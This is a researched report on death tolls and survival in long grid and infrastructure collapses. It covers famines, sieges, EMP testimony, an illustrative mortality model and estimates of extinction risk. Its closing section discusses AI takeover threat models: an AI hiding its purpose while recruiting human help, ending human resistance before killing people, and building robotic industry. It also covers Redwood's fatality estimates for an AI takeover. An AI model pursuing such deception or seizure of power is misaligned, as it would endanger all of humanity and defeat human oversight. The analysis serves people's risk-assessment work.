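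Famine usually increases theft more than revolt. In Ireland, the number of people sent for trial rose from about 18,000 in 1846 to 42,000 in 1849, and many had stolen food or livestock. The only armed rising of those years, in 1848, ended after a skirmish around a farmhouse. Starving people have little strength to fight, and many Irish emigrated. Revolt is more likely when people are hungry but still strong. Bread shortages in Petrograd helped start the Russian Revolution in February 1917, when the city was far from famine.

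Sarajevo is the closest modern example of a European city living for years without reliable services. Bosnian Serb forces besieged it from April 1992 to early 1996 and repeatedly cut off water, gas and electricity to about 350,000 people. Residents burned furniture, grew vegetables on balconies and carried water home from a brewery's spring, sometimes under fire. Teachers held classes in basements. The American relief engineer Fred Cuny had a water treatment plant built inside a road tunnel, where shells could not reach it.

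Criminal gangs helped defend Sarajevo in 1992, then robbed residents, kidnapped people to dig trenches and murdered Serb civilians. The government moved against the gang leaders in October 1993, which shows that authorities can regain some control during a siege. The political scientist Peter Andreas argues that smuggling across the front lines helped Sarajevo survive but gave people on both sides a reason to let the siege continue.

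Shells and bullets killed most of the victims of the siege of Sarajevo. There was no famine, largely because outside food kept arriving. A United Nations airlift brought in about 160,000 tonnes of supplies over three and a half years, or 125 tonnes a day. If all of it had been food, it would have provided about 1,250 calories per person per day. Road convoys and a tunnel under the airport brought in more. Sarajevo therefore shows that a city can stay organized through years of hardship, but not that it could do so without outside food.

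### How conflict changes the death toll

At Leningrad's murder rate, a city of one million would lose about 1,400 people a year, or 0.14 percent of its population. A famine at the formal threshold would kill 7 percent over the same period. Ordinary crime would matter mainly through its effects on food, repairs, movement and disease. Organized killing can be much deadlier. In Rwanda in 1994, officials and militias organized the murder of at least 500,000 people, at least 7 percent of the population, in about 100 days.

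Rationing fails if drivers are afraid to deliver food. A city of one million needs about 30 truckloads of grain a day. If robbers seize three, the city loses a tenth of its supply, but if half the drivers then refuse to work, it loses half. Armed escorts help only if the guards are honest and have enough to eat. In Gaza, armed men looted 98 of the 109 trucks in one aid convoy in November 2024, after more than a year of war. Police had largely stopped guarding such convoys, partly because Israeli strikes had killed some of them.

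Violence can greatly prolong an outage. In the earlier repair model, crews who fix 10 sites a day while 5 more fail need 40 days to repair 200. If danger confines them to daylight and they fix only 6 a day, they need 200 days. If copper thieves also disable one more site a day, the crews never finish. Residents can shorten an outage by cooperating to guard substations, feed crews and report broken lines.

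Migration saves lives only if other places accept the people who leave. In September 1939, Britain moved about 1.5 million people out of its cities in three days and housed most of them with rural households, which could not legally refuse. Three days after Hurricane Katrina struck, by contrast, police from the suburb of Gretna blocked a bridge and turned back people trying to walk out of New Orleans.

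Conflict also interrupts the work that prevents epidemics. During Haiti's cholera outbreak in November 2010, riots against United Nations peacekeepers in Cap-Haïtien stopped aid workers from chlorinating water and delivering supplies for several days. Latrines, burials and clean wells depend on neighbors agreeing on rules and following them.

### Whether short outages are a guide to a year alone

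Quarantelli warned against applying his findings to every event. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay the Social Science Research Council published after Katrina, he argues that a catastrophe differs in kind from a disaster. In a catastrophe, most buildings and services fail at once, local officials cannot do their jobs, and neighboring towns are too badly hit to help. He expected individuals to behave about as well as in smaller disasters around the time of impact, but organizations to perform worse. Anecdotal reports suggested that only about two-thirds of New Orleans police officers stayed on duty.

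Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from conditions that would not last in a global collapse. Van Brown summarizes why Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes thought people pull together: they face the same outside threat, agree on what needs doing, and temporarily forget differences in status. During a flood, everyone wants the water to go down. After four months without deliveries, a family with a full cellar and a family with an empty one want different things, and they may be a threat to each other. People also behave differently if they no longer expect the emergency to end.

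Evidence from short outages can be extended to the first few weeks of a much larger one. It is good evidence that most people would not turn on one another within days, although cities with hungry residents and distrusted police could see serious looting almost immediately. It cannot show how people would behave after a year. Famines and sieges are a better guide to that, but even Leningrad and Sarajevo had some food from outside and governments that could enforce rationing. No modern country has gone a year without both electricity and help from abroad.

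Order would probably break down unevenly, with some towns sharing grain while others closed their roads. A government that still had grain would have the best chance of keeping order if it began deliveries before household food ran out.

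## Estimates of total deaths in a long national or global collapse

The most repeated estimate of deaths in a long collapse is that 90 percent of Americans, about 306 million people today, would die within a year of losing electricity nationwide. The estimate comes from congressional hearings on the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and some of the witnesses later applied it to solar storms.

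### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

In July 2004 the commission that Congress created to study the EMP threat presented its first report to the House Armed Services Committee. Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman who had pushed for the commission, suggested that the population might shrink by "a good two-thirds" to the number that the technology of a century earlier could support. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, replied that the population of the late 19th century had been smaller by "almost a factor of 10." In March 2005 Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an attack might kill 90 percent of Americans. That figure may come directly from his earlier comparison, since a population reduced by a factor of 10 has lost 90 percent of its people.

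The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019) reproduces these exchanges. It also quotes Wood telling the senators that the commission estimated more than a year without power would kill "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more." Ninety percent of Americans would have been more than 260 million people. SpaceWar reported the testimony as a warning that millions could die. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005) records the much less severe view of another witness, a Homeland Security official, who expected the telephone network to suffer serious disruption but recover rapidly.

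The best-known exchange came on July 10, 2008, and the transcript is in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Bartlett had read William Forstchen's novel *One Second After* before publication. He told the hearing that in the novel, a year after the attack, 90 percent of Americans are dead, only 25,000 people remain alive in New York City, and the hills of North Carolina have lost 80 percent of their people. He asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million. He reasoned that the surviving 10 percent would be 30 million, about as many as could live in a basically rural economy.

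Later statements dropped Graham's caveat. Peter Pry, who had worked on the commission's staff, told Congress that an EMP catastrophe "could kill 9 of 10 Americans" (Pry 2014, *Electromagnetic Pulse*). A year later he gave the figure as "up to 9 of 10" (Pry 2015, *The EMP Threat*). James Woolsey, a former CIA director, attributed "up to 90 percent" to the commission (Woolsey 2015, *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe*). According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, Woolsey told senators at the same hearing that there were two estimates of deaths within a year or so, two-thirds and 90 percent, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly.

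That report is the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008). Graham, Woolsey and Pry defended the warning in *The National Interest*, but the passage they quoted from the report predicted only that "many people may ultimately die." They relied on commissioners' statements at hearings for the percentages. They would probably have used a calculation from the report if it had contained one.

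The three men called it a "preposterous falsehood" that the warning came from the novel. The dates support them, since Wood gave the 90 percent figure three years before Bartlett described the book. But Forstchen wrote after the commission's first report and may have drawn on it, so the agreement between the novel and the commission is not independent evidence for either.

*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of hearings, government reports and published research, looked for the origin of the 90 percent claim. The reviewers found no published model behind it and could not validate a primary source. They still thought a long collapse was possible, accepted that food and water supplies would fail in one, and urged the government to plan for it.

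Exaggeration does harm even when the danger is real. In *Testimony of George H. Baker* (2015), Baker warned Congress that exaggeration leads policymakers to dismiss the subject as conspiracy theory. He had been on the commission's principal staff and wanted the government to do much more to protect the grid.

### Whether an old population size is a limit

The only reasoning anyone has offered for the two percentages is historical. Graham, Woolsey and Pry note that the United States had 50 million people in 1882, when its first electric grid opened, 85 percent fewer than in 2019. In 1922, before electricity reached most of the country, it had 110 million, or two-thirds fewer than in 2019. They argue that if the country lost its technology, it could support only as many people as it did in those years.

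Wood's factor of 10 was too large. The census counted 63 million people in 1890 and 76 million in 1900, and the population in 2004 was about 293 million, four or five times as many. A fall to the 1890 or 1900 level would mean losing 74 to 78 percent of the population.

The more basic problem is that food did not limit the American population in 1882. The country exported grain, still had unplowed land, and was growing quickly through births and immigration. China had roughly 430 million people in 1850, with no synthetic fertilizer or engines and less farmland than the United States has now.

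American farmers harvest about 36 million hectares of corn a year. At the 1880s yield of about 1.6 tonnes per hectare, that land would produce about 58 million tonnes. By a rough calculation, this would give about 80 percent of Americans a full ration of 2,100 calories a day, without counting wheat, soybeans or pasture.

This assumes somebody could plant and harvest the crop. In 1882 the United States had millions of working horses, suitable tools and farmers who knew how to use them, and Chinese farmers had centuries of practice at returning human waste to the soil. Americans today have little of this, so if fuel ran out everywhere and grain stayed in its silos, far fewer people could survive than lived in the country in 1882. The historical comparison cannot show how likely that is.

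### Estimates with a stated method

Other studies of long blackouts publish more of their reasoning, but most estimate something other than deaths. In the 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reports estimated economic losses of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and insurance claims of $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion. The summary predicts that mortality would rise as health and safety systems fail but gives no number.

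Spain, New York and Puerto Rico saw about 10 excess deaths per million people per day. At that rate, two weeks without power for all 93 million people would kill very roughly 13,000, or about 0.014% of them.

The 2019 review describes two estimates for an extreme solar storm. A 2013 report for Lloyd's estimated that 20 million to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. John Kappenman, an engineering consultant, estimated that a storm as strong as one in 1921 would leave 130 million people without power. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability organization, objected that nobody could independently confirm his results. Its own study predicted only a brief instability, but NERC had not tested its model against past storms or submitted the study for peer review.

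| Estimate | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, 2005 | 90% of Americans | Deaths | Possibly a comparison with the 19th century |
| Woolsey, 2015 | Two-thirds or 90% | Deaths within about a year | Attributed to the commission |
| Kappenman, 2008 | 130 million | People who lose power | Simulation of a solar storm |
| Lloyd's, 2013 | 20–40 million | People at risk of a long outage | Simulation of a solar storm |
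| Lloyd's and Cambridge, 2015 | 93 million | People who lose power | Scenario of a cyberattack |

The model by Blouin and colleagues also gives no death toll, though it comes closer by estimating how many calories would reach people.

### An illustrative estimate for one country

The accounting formula can be used to build an estimate that states every assumption. The example here is a hypothetical industrial country of 100 million people that loses all grid power at the start of winter. It has the same proportion of patients who depend on machines, dialysis or insulin as the United States, which comes to 1.26 million people. Relief means food, fuel, medicine, equipment and crews from other countries.

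The table gives the share of each exposed group that dies by the end of a week, three months and a year.

| Cause | People exposed | With relief | Without relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of medical power, dialysis or insulin | 1.26 million | 1%, 10%, 30% | 5%, 50%, 80% |
| Heat and cold | 100 million | 0.007%, 0.09%, 0.14% | 0.007%, 0.27%, 0.42% |
| Waterborne disease | 100 million | 0, 0.01%, 0.03% | 0, 0.65%, 1.3% |
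| Hunger | 100 million | 0, 0.1%, 0.5% | 0, 1%, 10% |
| Violence | 100 million | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.035%, 0.14% |

The one-year estimates are based on real cases where possible. After a year without relief, nearly all dialysis and ventilator patients would be dead, along with most people with type 1 diabetes and perhaps half of those on home oxygen. The estimate of 30 percent with relief lies between the death rates of dialysis patients in Puerto Rico and in wartime Tigray. The estimates of deaths from cold apply the Texas death rate to a 20-week winter, and triple that rate if there is no relief. The disease estimates are based on Zimbabwe in 2008–09 and Hamburg in 1892.

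The death rate from hunger is the hardest to estimate. With relief, the estimate is based on the western Netherlands in 1944–45. Without relief, it is close to the middle of the range for Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33. Nobody would be confiscating food on the scale that Soviet officials did, but Ukraine had working railways, which this scenario lacks. The estimate for violence uses Leningrad's murder rate.

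Multiplying the people exposed by the shares and adding up the causes gives these totals:

| Duration | Deaths with relief | Deaths without relief | Lives saved by relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Three months | 330,000 | 2.6 million | 2.3 million |
| One year | 1.0 million | 12.9 million | 11.8 million |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume a total blackout throughout, but a real government would restore some power within weeks. Adding up deaths by cause also counts some people twice, which inflates the largest total by about 300,000.

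With relief, the totals equal roughly 30 deaths per million people per day, about three times the rate in Spain, New York and Puerto Rico. That seems reasonable for a country too large to evacuate its patients. Relief would make a modest difference in the first week because few shipments would arrive in time and most people would still have food.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one cause of death at a time in the year without relief shows which assumption most affects the total. The low values are the with-relief figures in the first table. The high value for medical patients assumes that all of them die, and the one for heat and cold is ten times the Texas rate. The other high values come from severe historical cases, including Leningrad for hunger, where a larger share of civilians died than in Soviet Ukraine, Biafra or the Netherlands.

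| Cause changed | Share of exposed people who die | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of medical power, dialysis or insulin | 30% to 100% | 12.2–13.1 million |
| Heat and cold | 0.14% to 1.4% | 12.6–13.8 million |
| Waterborne disease | 0.03% to 6%, as among refugees in Goma | 11.6–17.6 million |
| Violence | 0 to 7%, as in Rwanda | 12.7–19.7 million |
| Hunger | 0.5% to 40%, as in Leningrad | 3.4–42.9 million |

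Hunger changes the total by nearly 40 million, more than the other four causes combined. Even if every patient who depends on a machine or insulin died, the total would rise by only 250,000.

For 90 percent of Americans to die, hunger would have to kill about nine in ten of the people who survived everything else. Even among the Soviet prisoners of war, who could not leave to look for food, 60 percent died. Still, a 90 percent death rate is physically possible. About 80 percent of Americans live in urban areas, and almost all of them would die if no food reached any city for a year and nobody left.

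The death toll therefore depends mostly on whether a country can move its own grain. The United States holds enough corn and wheat to feed everyone for more than a year, so its hunger deaths could stay near the bottom of the range if trucks, trains and barges kept running on rationed fuel. Japan grows much less of its own food and could run short even if it managed its response well.

The commission's witnesses disagreed about whether vehicles would still work after an EMP attack. Bartlett suggested in 2008 that people could travel only on foot or in very old cars, and Graham replied that the commission's limited tests supported Bartlett's description. Baker told Congress in 2015 that the same tests showed that vehicles, hand-held radios and unconnected portable generators tend to survive. If Baker is right, the country would still have trucks to carry grain, and the main shortage would be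 diesel. A cyberattack that shut down the grid would also leave most trucks working.

### Why a global collapse is different

A country of 100 million needs about 60,000 tonnes of grain a day for a full ration, which one large grain ship can carry. A year's supply would be less than 5 percent of the grain normally traded between countries. Other countries could therefore feed one collapsed country, though its ports would need generators to unload the grain. If every country lost power at once, no unaffected country would be left to send it.

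Even without a global collapse, help becomes harder to deliver as the affected area grows. Graham explained in 2004 that people from the surrounding country could help a single city hit by a nuclear explosion, whereas an EMP attack would cover too much ground for helpers at the edges to reach the middle quickly. A square region 100 kilometers wide with 100 people per square kilometer has one million people and 400 kilometers of border, or 2,500 people for each kilometer across which help can arrive. At the same density, a region ten times as wide has 25,000. Baker thought that after a continental-scale event, help from unaffected regions might be "scarce or nonexistent."

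Spare parts would also be hard to get. American utilities buy about 85 percent of their heaviest grid equipment abroad, and the 2019 review puts delivery at nearly three years in normal times. Ukraine could rely on foreign factories, but in a global collapse those factories would have no power either, so engineers would have to repair one damaged network with parts from another.

In a global collapse, people would also have no unaffected region to flee to. Puerto Rican dialysis patients flew to Florida, and millions of Venezuelans left for neighboring countries during their crisis. People could still move from cities to farming areas, but those areas would have lost power too.

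Woolsey and Pry both warned that a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 would put billions of lives at risk worldwide. Like the Lloyd's figures, this is an estimate of people at risk, not of deaths. Applying the illustrative 13 percent to the whole world gives about 1.1 billion deaths in a year, but one country's percentage is a poor guide to the rest. Poorer countries have fewer patients on machines and more people who grow their own food, while countries that import most of their grain would do much worse. Deaths would continue into the second year because the next harvests would shrink for lack of fertilizer and fuel.

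No past event tests these estimates. Strong solar storms struck in 1859 and 1921, but, as Pry observed, people in 1859 did not depend on electricity. The 1989 storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours, but its neighbors were still able to help. Iraq, Gaza and Leningrad all received some supplies from outside. The COVID-19 pandemic is probably the closest thing to a shock that struck every country at once, but it left power, farms and shipping largely intact. Even so, by April 2020, 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of medical supplies or other goods, according to the World Trade Organization.

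## Who would survive, and whether collapse could cause extinction

If power failed worldwide and trade stopped, people who already grow their own food by hand would have the best chance of surviving. They are among the world's poorest, and nobody counts them directly. Agencies count people without electricity and people on small farms, but many in each group could not feed themselves.

### Two rough counts

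The World Bank (2026) reports that 655 million people, about 8 percent of humanity, had no electricity in 2024, and that more than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Energy Agency's total for that year was 730 million, according to pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025). The totals may differ because the World Bank relies mainly on household surveys and the agency on figures from governments and utilities.

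Not all of these people farm. In sub-Saharan Africa, 447 million people without power live in the countryside and more than 110 million live in towns, where most people buy their food.

The count of small farms is larger. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) estimates that 85 percent of the world's roughly 570 million farms, or about 485 million, cover less than two hectares. FAO's *The economic lives of smallholder farmers* (2015) estimated that about two billion people lived in households with farms this small. If that number has not changed much since, it is about a quarter of humanity.

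These farms have only 9 percent of the world's agricultural land, or roughly 0.9 hectares each. Suppose a family of 4.2 plants all of it with grain, harvests 1.5 tonnes per hectare and loses a fifth to seed and spoilage:

0.9 hectares × 1.5 tonnes × 3.5 million calories × 0.8 = 3.8 million calories

The family needs 3.2 million calories a year at 2,100 per person per day, so it has a small surplus. If the yield falls to one tonne, as on the unfertilized strip at Rothamsted, the family grows only 78 percent of what it needs. Many families would be far from this average, since some of the land is pasture, many families have less than half a hectare, and others get two harvests a year.

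### Why a small farm is not self-sufficient

Smallholders have small farms, but they don't necessarily live on what they grow. According to a text published by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, even subsistence farmers grow at best enough for their families, and in most cases less. CMI, a Norwegian development research institute, divides smallholders into net sellers and net buyers of food. A family of net buyers might harvest enough for nine months and buy food for the other three with a son's wages from the city. In a collapse, it would lose both the wages and the market where it buys food.

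Many smallholders also depend on factory-made fertilizer. Nearly 98 percent of China's farmers work less than two hectares, but China is one of the heaviest users of fertilizer. Asian farmers apply on average roughly 170 kilograms of fertilizer nutrients per hectare of cropland a year, compared with a world average of about 115 and about 20 in sub-Saharan Africa. If supplies stopped, a Chinese rice farmer with half a hectare could therefore lose a larger share of the harvest than a Kenyan farmer with two.

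FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food* (2021) reports that the share of national food supply grown by smallholders, who farm less than two hectares, ranges from 80 percent in China to the low single digits in Brazil and Nigeria. Tens of millions of Nigerians farm with hand tools, so the low figure there suggests that the two-hectare limit is a poor way to identify people who could live without industry.

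The effects of losing other supplies would take longer to appear. Many African farmers buy hybrid corn seed, and most families rely on vaccines, even those that have never had electricity. Measles killed about 2.6 million people a year before vaccination became widespread. The World Food Programme also feeds more than 100 million people a year, many of them in farming areas where war or drought has ruined the harvest.

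But the poorest farmers would have some advantages. About two billion people cook with wood, charcoal, coal or kerosene, and those who gather their own wood could still cook and boil water after the power failed. Many already carry water by hand, have a latrine and know which wild plants are safe to eat.

### An estimate of the self-feeding share

The table combines these figures. It assumes that about 600 million people live on China's small farms and that most people without power outside Africa live in the countryside. The halving is also an assumption, based on UNCTAD's statement that most subsistence farmers grow too little to feed their own families.

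| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in smallholder households | 2 billion | 24% |
| The same, without China | 1.4 billion | 17% |
| Half of that group | 700 million | 9% |
| Rural people without electricity | 530 million | 6% |
| Half of that group | 265 million | 3% |

Between 3 and 9 percent of people, or about 265 to 700 million, could probably feed themselves for years with no industrial inputs, grid power or trade. The 3 percent estimate is probably too low, because a family that grows 80 percent of its food gets thin but usually survives. The 9 percent estimate leaves out Chinese farmers, many of whom could also live on a poor harvest.

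This estimate counts only people who could live with no help from anyone, and far more could survive. Even after the yield losses that researchers expect without industrial inputs, the world would grow nearly enough grain for everyone if people ate all of it. However, according to an FAO summary, farms of more than 50 hectares supply about 60 percent of the world's dietary energy. Farms under two hectares produce nearly 60 percent of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Large farms would be the hardest to work without diesel, so survival in rich countries would depend on whether people could get labor to the fields and grain out of them.

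### Rodriguez's analysis

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) is the most detailed attempt to trace a collapse to its last survivors. She defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months, and works through three cases.

In her first case, half the world's people have already died, for example in a pandemic, but roads, buildings and power lines are undamaged. She estimates that there were 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers before the disaster. If half of them died and a tenth of the survivors, her minimum, kept their land, tools and seed, 50 to 100 million people could go on feeding themselves.

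Everyone else would live at first on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez, following the writer Lewis Dartnell, calls this time the grace period. She calculates that the stocks would support billions of people for only several months to a year, and expects armed groups to fight over them until the population had fallen to hundreds of millions or fewer. The stocks might then last the survivors up to a decade, giving them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. She expects several tens of millions to survive indefinitely.

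Whether city people could learn in time is uncertain. Rodriguez describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The Burke and Wills expedition in Australia, for example, had a local plant to eat but did not know how to prepare it safely. But she argues that people after a collapse would have libraries, knives, matches and neighbors who farm, and she found most of the knowledge the explorers had lacked in a popular survival handbook. The neighbors seem much more useful than the handbook, because someone with a book about growing potatoes still needs seed potatoes, land and food for the four months until harvest.

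She expects few survivors mainly because of disorder, not a lack of land. She cites an estimate that settled subsistence farmers could feed a population in the low billions, and possibly three billion with a mostly vegetarian diet and very advanced farming methods. If people shared food better than she expects, many more than tens of millions would live. Past famines suggest that starving people steal more often than they fight, but no famine has been global.

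A worldwide blackout would also differ from Rodriguez's first case because it would begin with eight billion people alive, not four billion. Stocks that would last four billion people a year would last eight billion only six months. But there would also be twice as many farmers, so her method would give 100 to 200 million people who could feed themselves, below the 265 to 700 million in the table. Her assumption that infrastructure is undamaged fits a cyberattack fairly well, but not a nuclear war. Rodriguez doubts that her first case would lead to collapse everywhere, because four billion people would probably keep some systems running.

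She acknowledges that the work is rough. She spent five to ten hours on survival without food, water and power systems, and one or two on conflict. She says that her calculation of the grace period relies on poor sources and may leave out grain stored for animals, which would lengthen the period.

### The smallest population that could recover

A species can die out even if a few members survive. In a very small group, relatives have to have children together, which makes inherited diseases more common, and bad luck can end the group. If only ten children are born, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all are the same sex. A bad winter or measles outbreak is a much greater danger. The minimum viable population is the smallest group that researchers expect to sustain itself over generations despite these problems.

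Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to recover, assuming a reasonable balance of men and women. A RAND team, whose leader described its work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, thought a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even 5,000 people are fewer than one in a million of those now alive.

Neither number is a sharp limit. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from only about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Small groups could also find one another. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to meet another. This calculation leaves out mountains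 and oceans, and it assumes that bands would not avoid each other for fear of disease.

She thinks the chance of extinction would exceed 50 percent only if the number of survivors fell to between 8,000 and 80,000. A collapse would have to kill 99.999 percent of the world's population to leave 80,000 people alive. In the illustrative estimate for one country cut off from all relief, 13 percent of people die within a year.

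### What happens if the groups are not independent

Rodriguez's most memorable argument concerns eight million survivors, one in a thousand of the present population, who live in 800 groups of 10,000. Suppose each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, which means that what happens to one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them die out is:

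0.99^800 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

On average eight groups would survive. The result depends heavily on the number of groups. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 percent risk of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45 percent. With eight groups of a million, it would be 92 percent. Rodriguez thinks 99 percent is far too high for groups that large, which is reasonable, since a million people would include many farmers and could occupy a wide area.

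She also says that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. One attacker that went on hunting survivors everywhere would link them very strongly. The effect can be tested by adding a chance, *c*, that a single cause kills every group. If that does not happen, each group dies out independently with probability *q*:

Chance that all die out = c + (1 − c) × q^800

The table sets *q* so that the overall risk to each group stays at 99 percent.

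| Chance of one cause that kills every group (*c*) | Risk to each group otherwise (*q*) | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 98.99% | 1% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 99% | 0 | 99% |

Each group faces the same danger in the first and last rows, but extinction is about 3,000 times more likely in the last. If there is a substantial chance of a shared cause, having 800 groups adds almost no protection, and the chance of extinction is the chance of that cause. The figure of 1 in 3,000 is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the groups' fates are independent.

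To cause extinction, a collapse of critical systems would have to reach every group of survivors. But it kills people who depend on power, piped water and deliveries, so the survivors would increasingly be people who depend on none of them. An attacker that kept every grid on Earth switched off for 20 years would do no further harm to a village that had never had one. To kill those villagers, it would have to reach them with soldiers, machines or a disease.

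An epidemic could still spread among the groups, though more slowly if few people traveled. Rodriguez also discusses the danger from the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors after a nuclear war. A long blackout would also threaten those that need backup generators to cool their fuel when the grid fails, because the generators need diesel. She expects meltdowns to add deaths without threatening everyone, since the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, and only a small part of that severely enough to kill. Sub-Saharan Africa, where most people without electricity live, has only one nuclear power plant, in South Africa.

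Hunger and drought would strike many regions at once, but with differing severity. Without a nuclear winter or other change in climate, it is hard to see what would make farming fail in the highlands of Ethiopia, Papua New Guinea and Peru in the same few years. *c* is probably very small for a loss of infrastructure alone, but it would be much larger if the attacker also had weapons able to reach remote places.

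### The dispute over AI and extinction

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction, wrote in Scientific American that his three-person team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, but not a collapse of infrastructure.

They concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve but did not rule it out. Detonating the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on a large scale might.

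The study lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of physical systems that could do it, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer explains that the last condition matters because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. This applies even more strongly to infrastructure than to the threats the team studied, since an AI that brought down the world's industry would lose most of the means to take that action.

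Critics who study existential risk replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. They argued that an AI need not choose one of three methods that researchers can already imagine and, more importantly, that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. On this view an AI needs only enough force to end resistance. Once people had lost control, it could cause their extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

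The sequence matters because RAND's arguments about remote survivors depend on someone still being free to hide. Slow methods could also work for a ruler with unlimited time. If the world's population shrank by 5 percent a year, it would fall from eight billion to 1,000 in about 310 years, without most people dying in any one year.

Rotterdam is weaker evidence that a blackout could bring about that loss of control. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and Dutch commanders surrendered to an enemy that could occupy the country and enforce its terms. An AI that had only switched off the power would have no forces to do that. Governments might still give in to a threat to keep the power off, but they would have a strong reason to destroy the data centers and power stations the AI depended on.

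Some people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously conclude that an AI without miraculous technology would need robots. Before killing everyone, it would have to replace the workers who run power stations, mine metals and make chips, and the industry needed to do that might have to approach the size of today's world economy. This project would be hard to hide and vulnerable to attack until it was finished. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that relied on the same grid as its victims, and on chips that people make, would destroy its own means of survival by causing a collapse.

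An AI might get around part of this requirement by running a few robots for years on salvaged solar panels and computers, or by keeping some people alive as workers. Salvage is risky when nobody is making replacement chips, and an AI that kept workers alive would have to stop short of a total collapse. An AI that already had a complete robotic industry would hardly need a blackout to defeat humanity, because it could instead take over the land, water and energy that people depend on.

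Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AI systems held effectively all power, about half of all people would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 percent. If everyone dies in a quarter of outcomes and about 35 percent of people die in the rest, the average share who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51 percent.

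The largest part of the extinction estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion, in which AI systems remake the planet for their own purposes and people die as a side effect. The author argues that keeping people alive would take very little of these systems' resources, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. The author calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and a reader who accepted much of the reasoning replied that AI systems were far less likely to care. The estimates all assume that a takeover has already succeeded, and none depends on a failure of power, water or food supplies.
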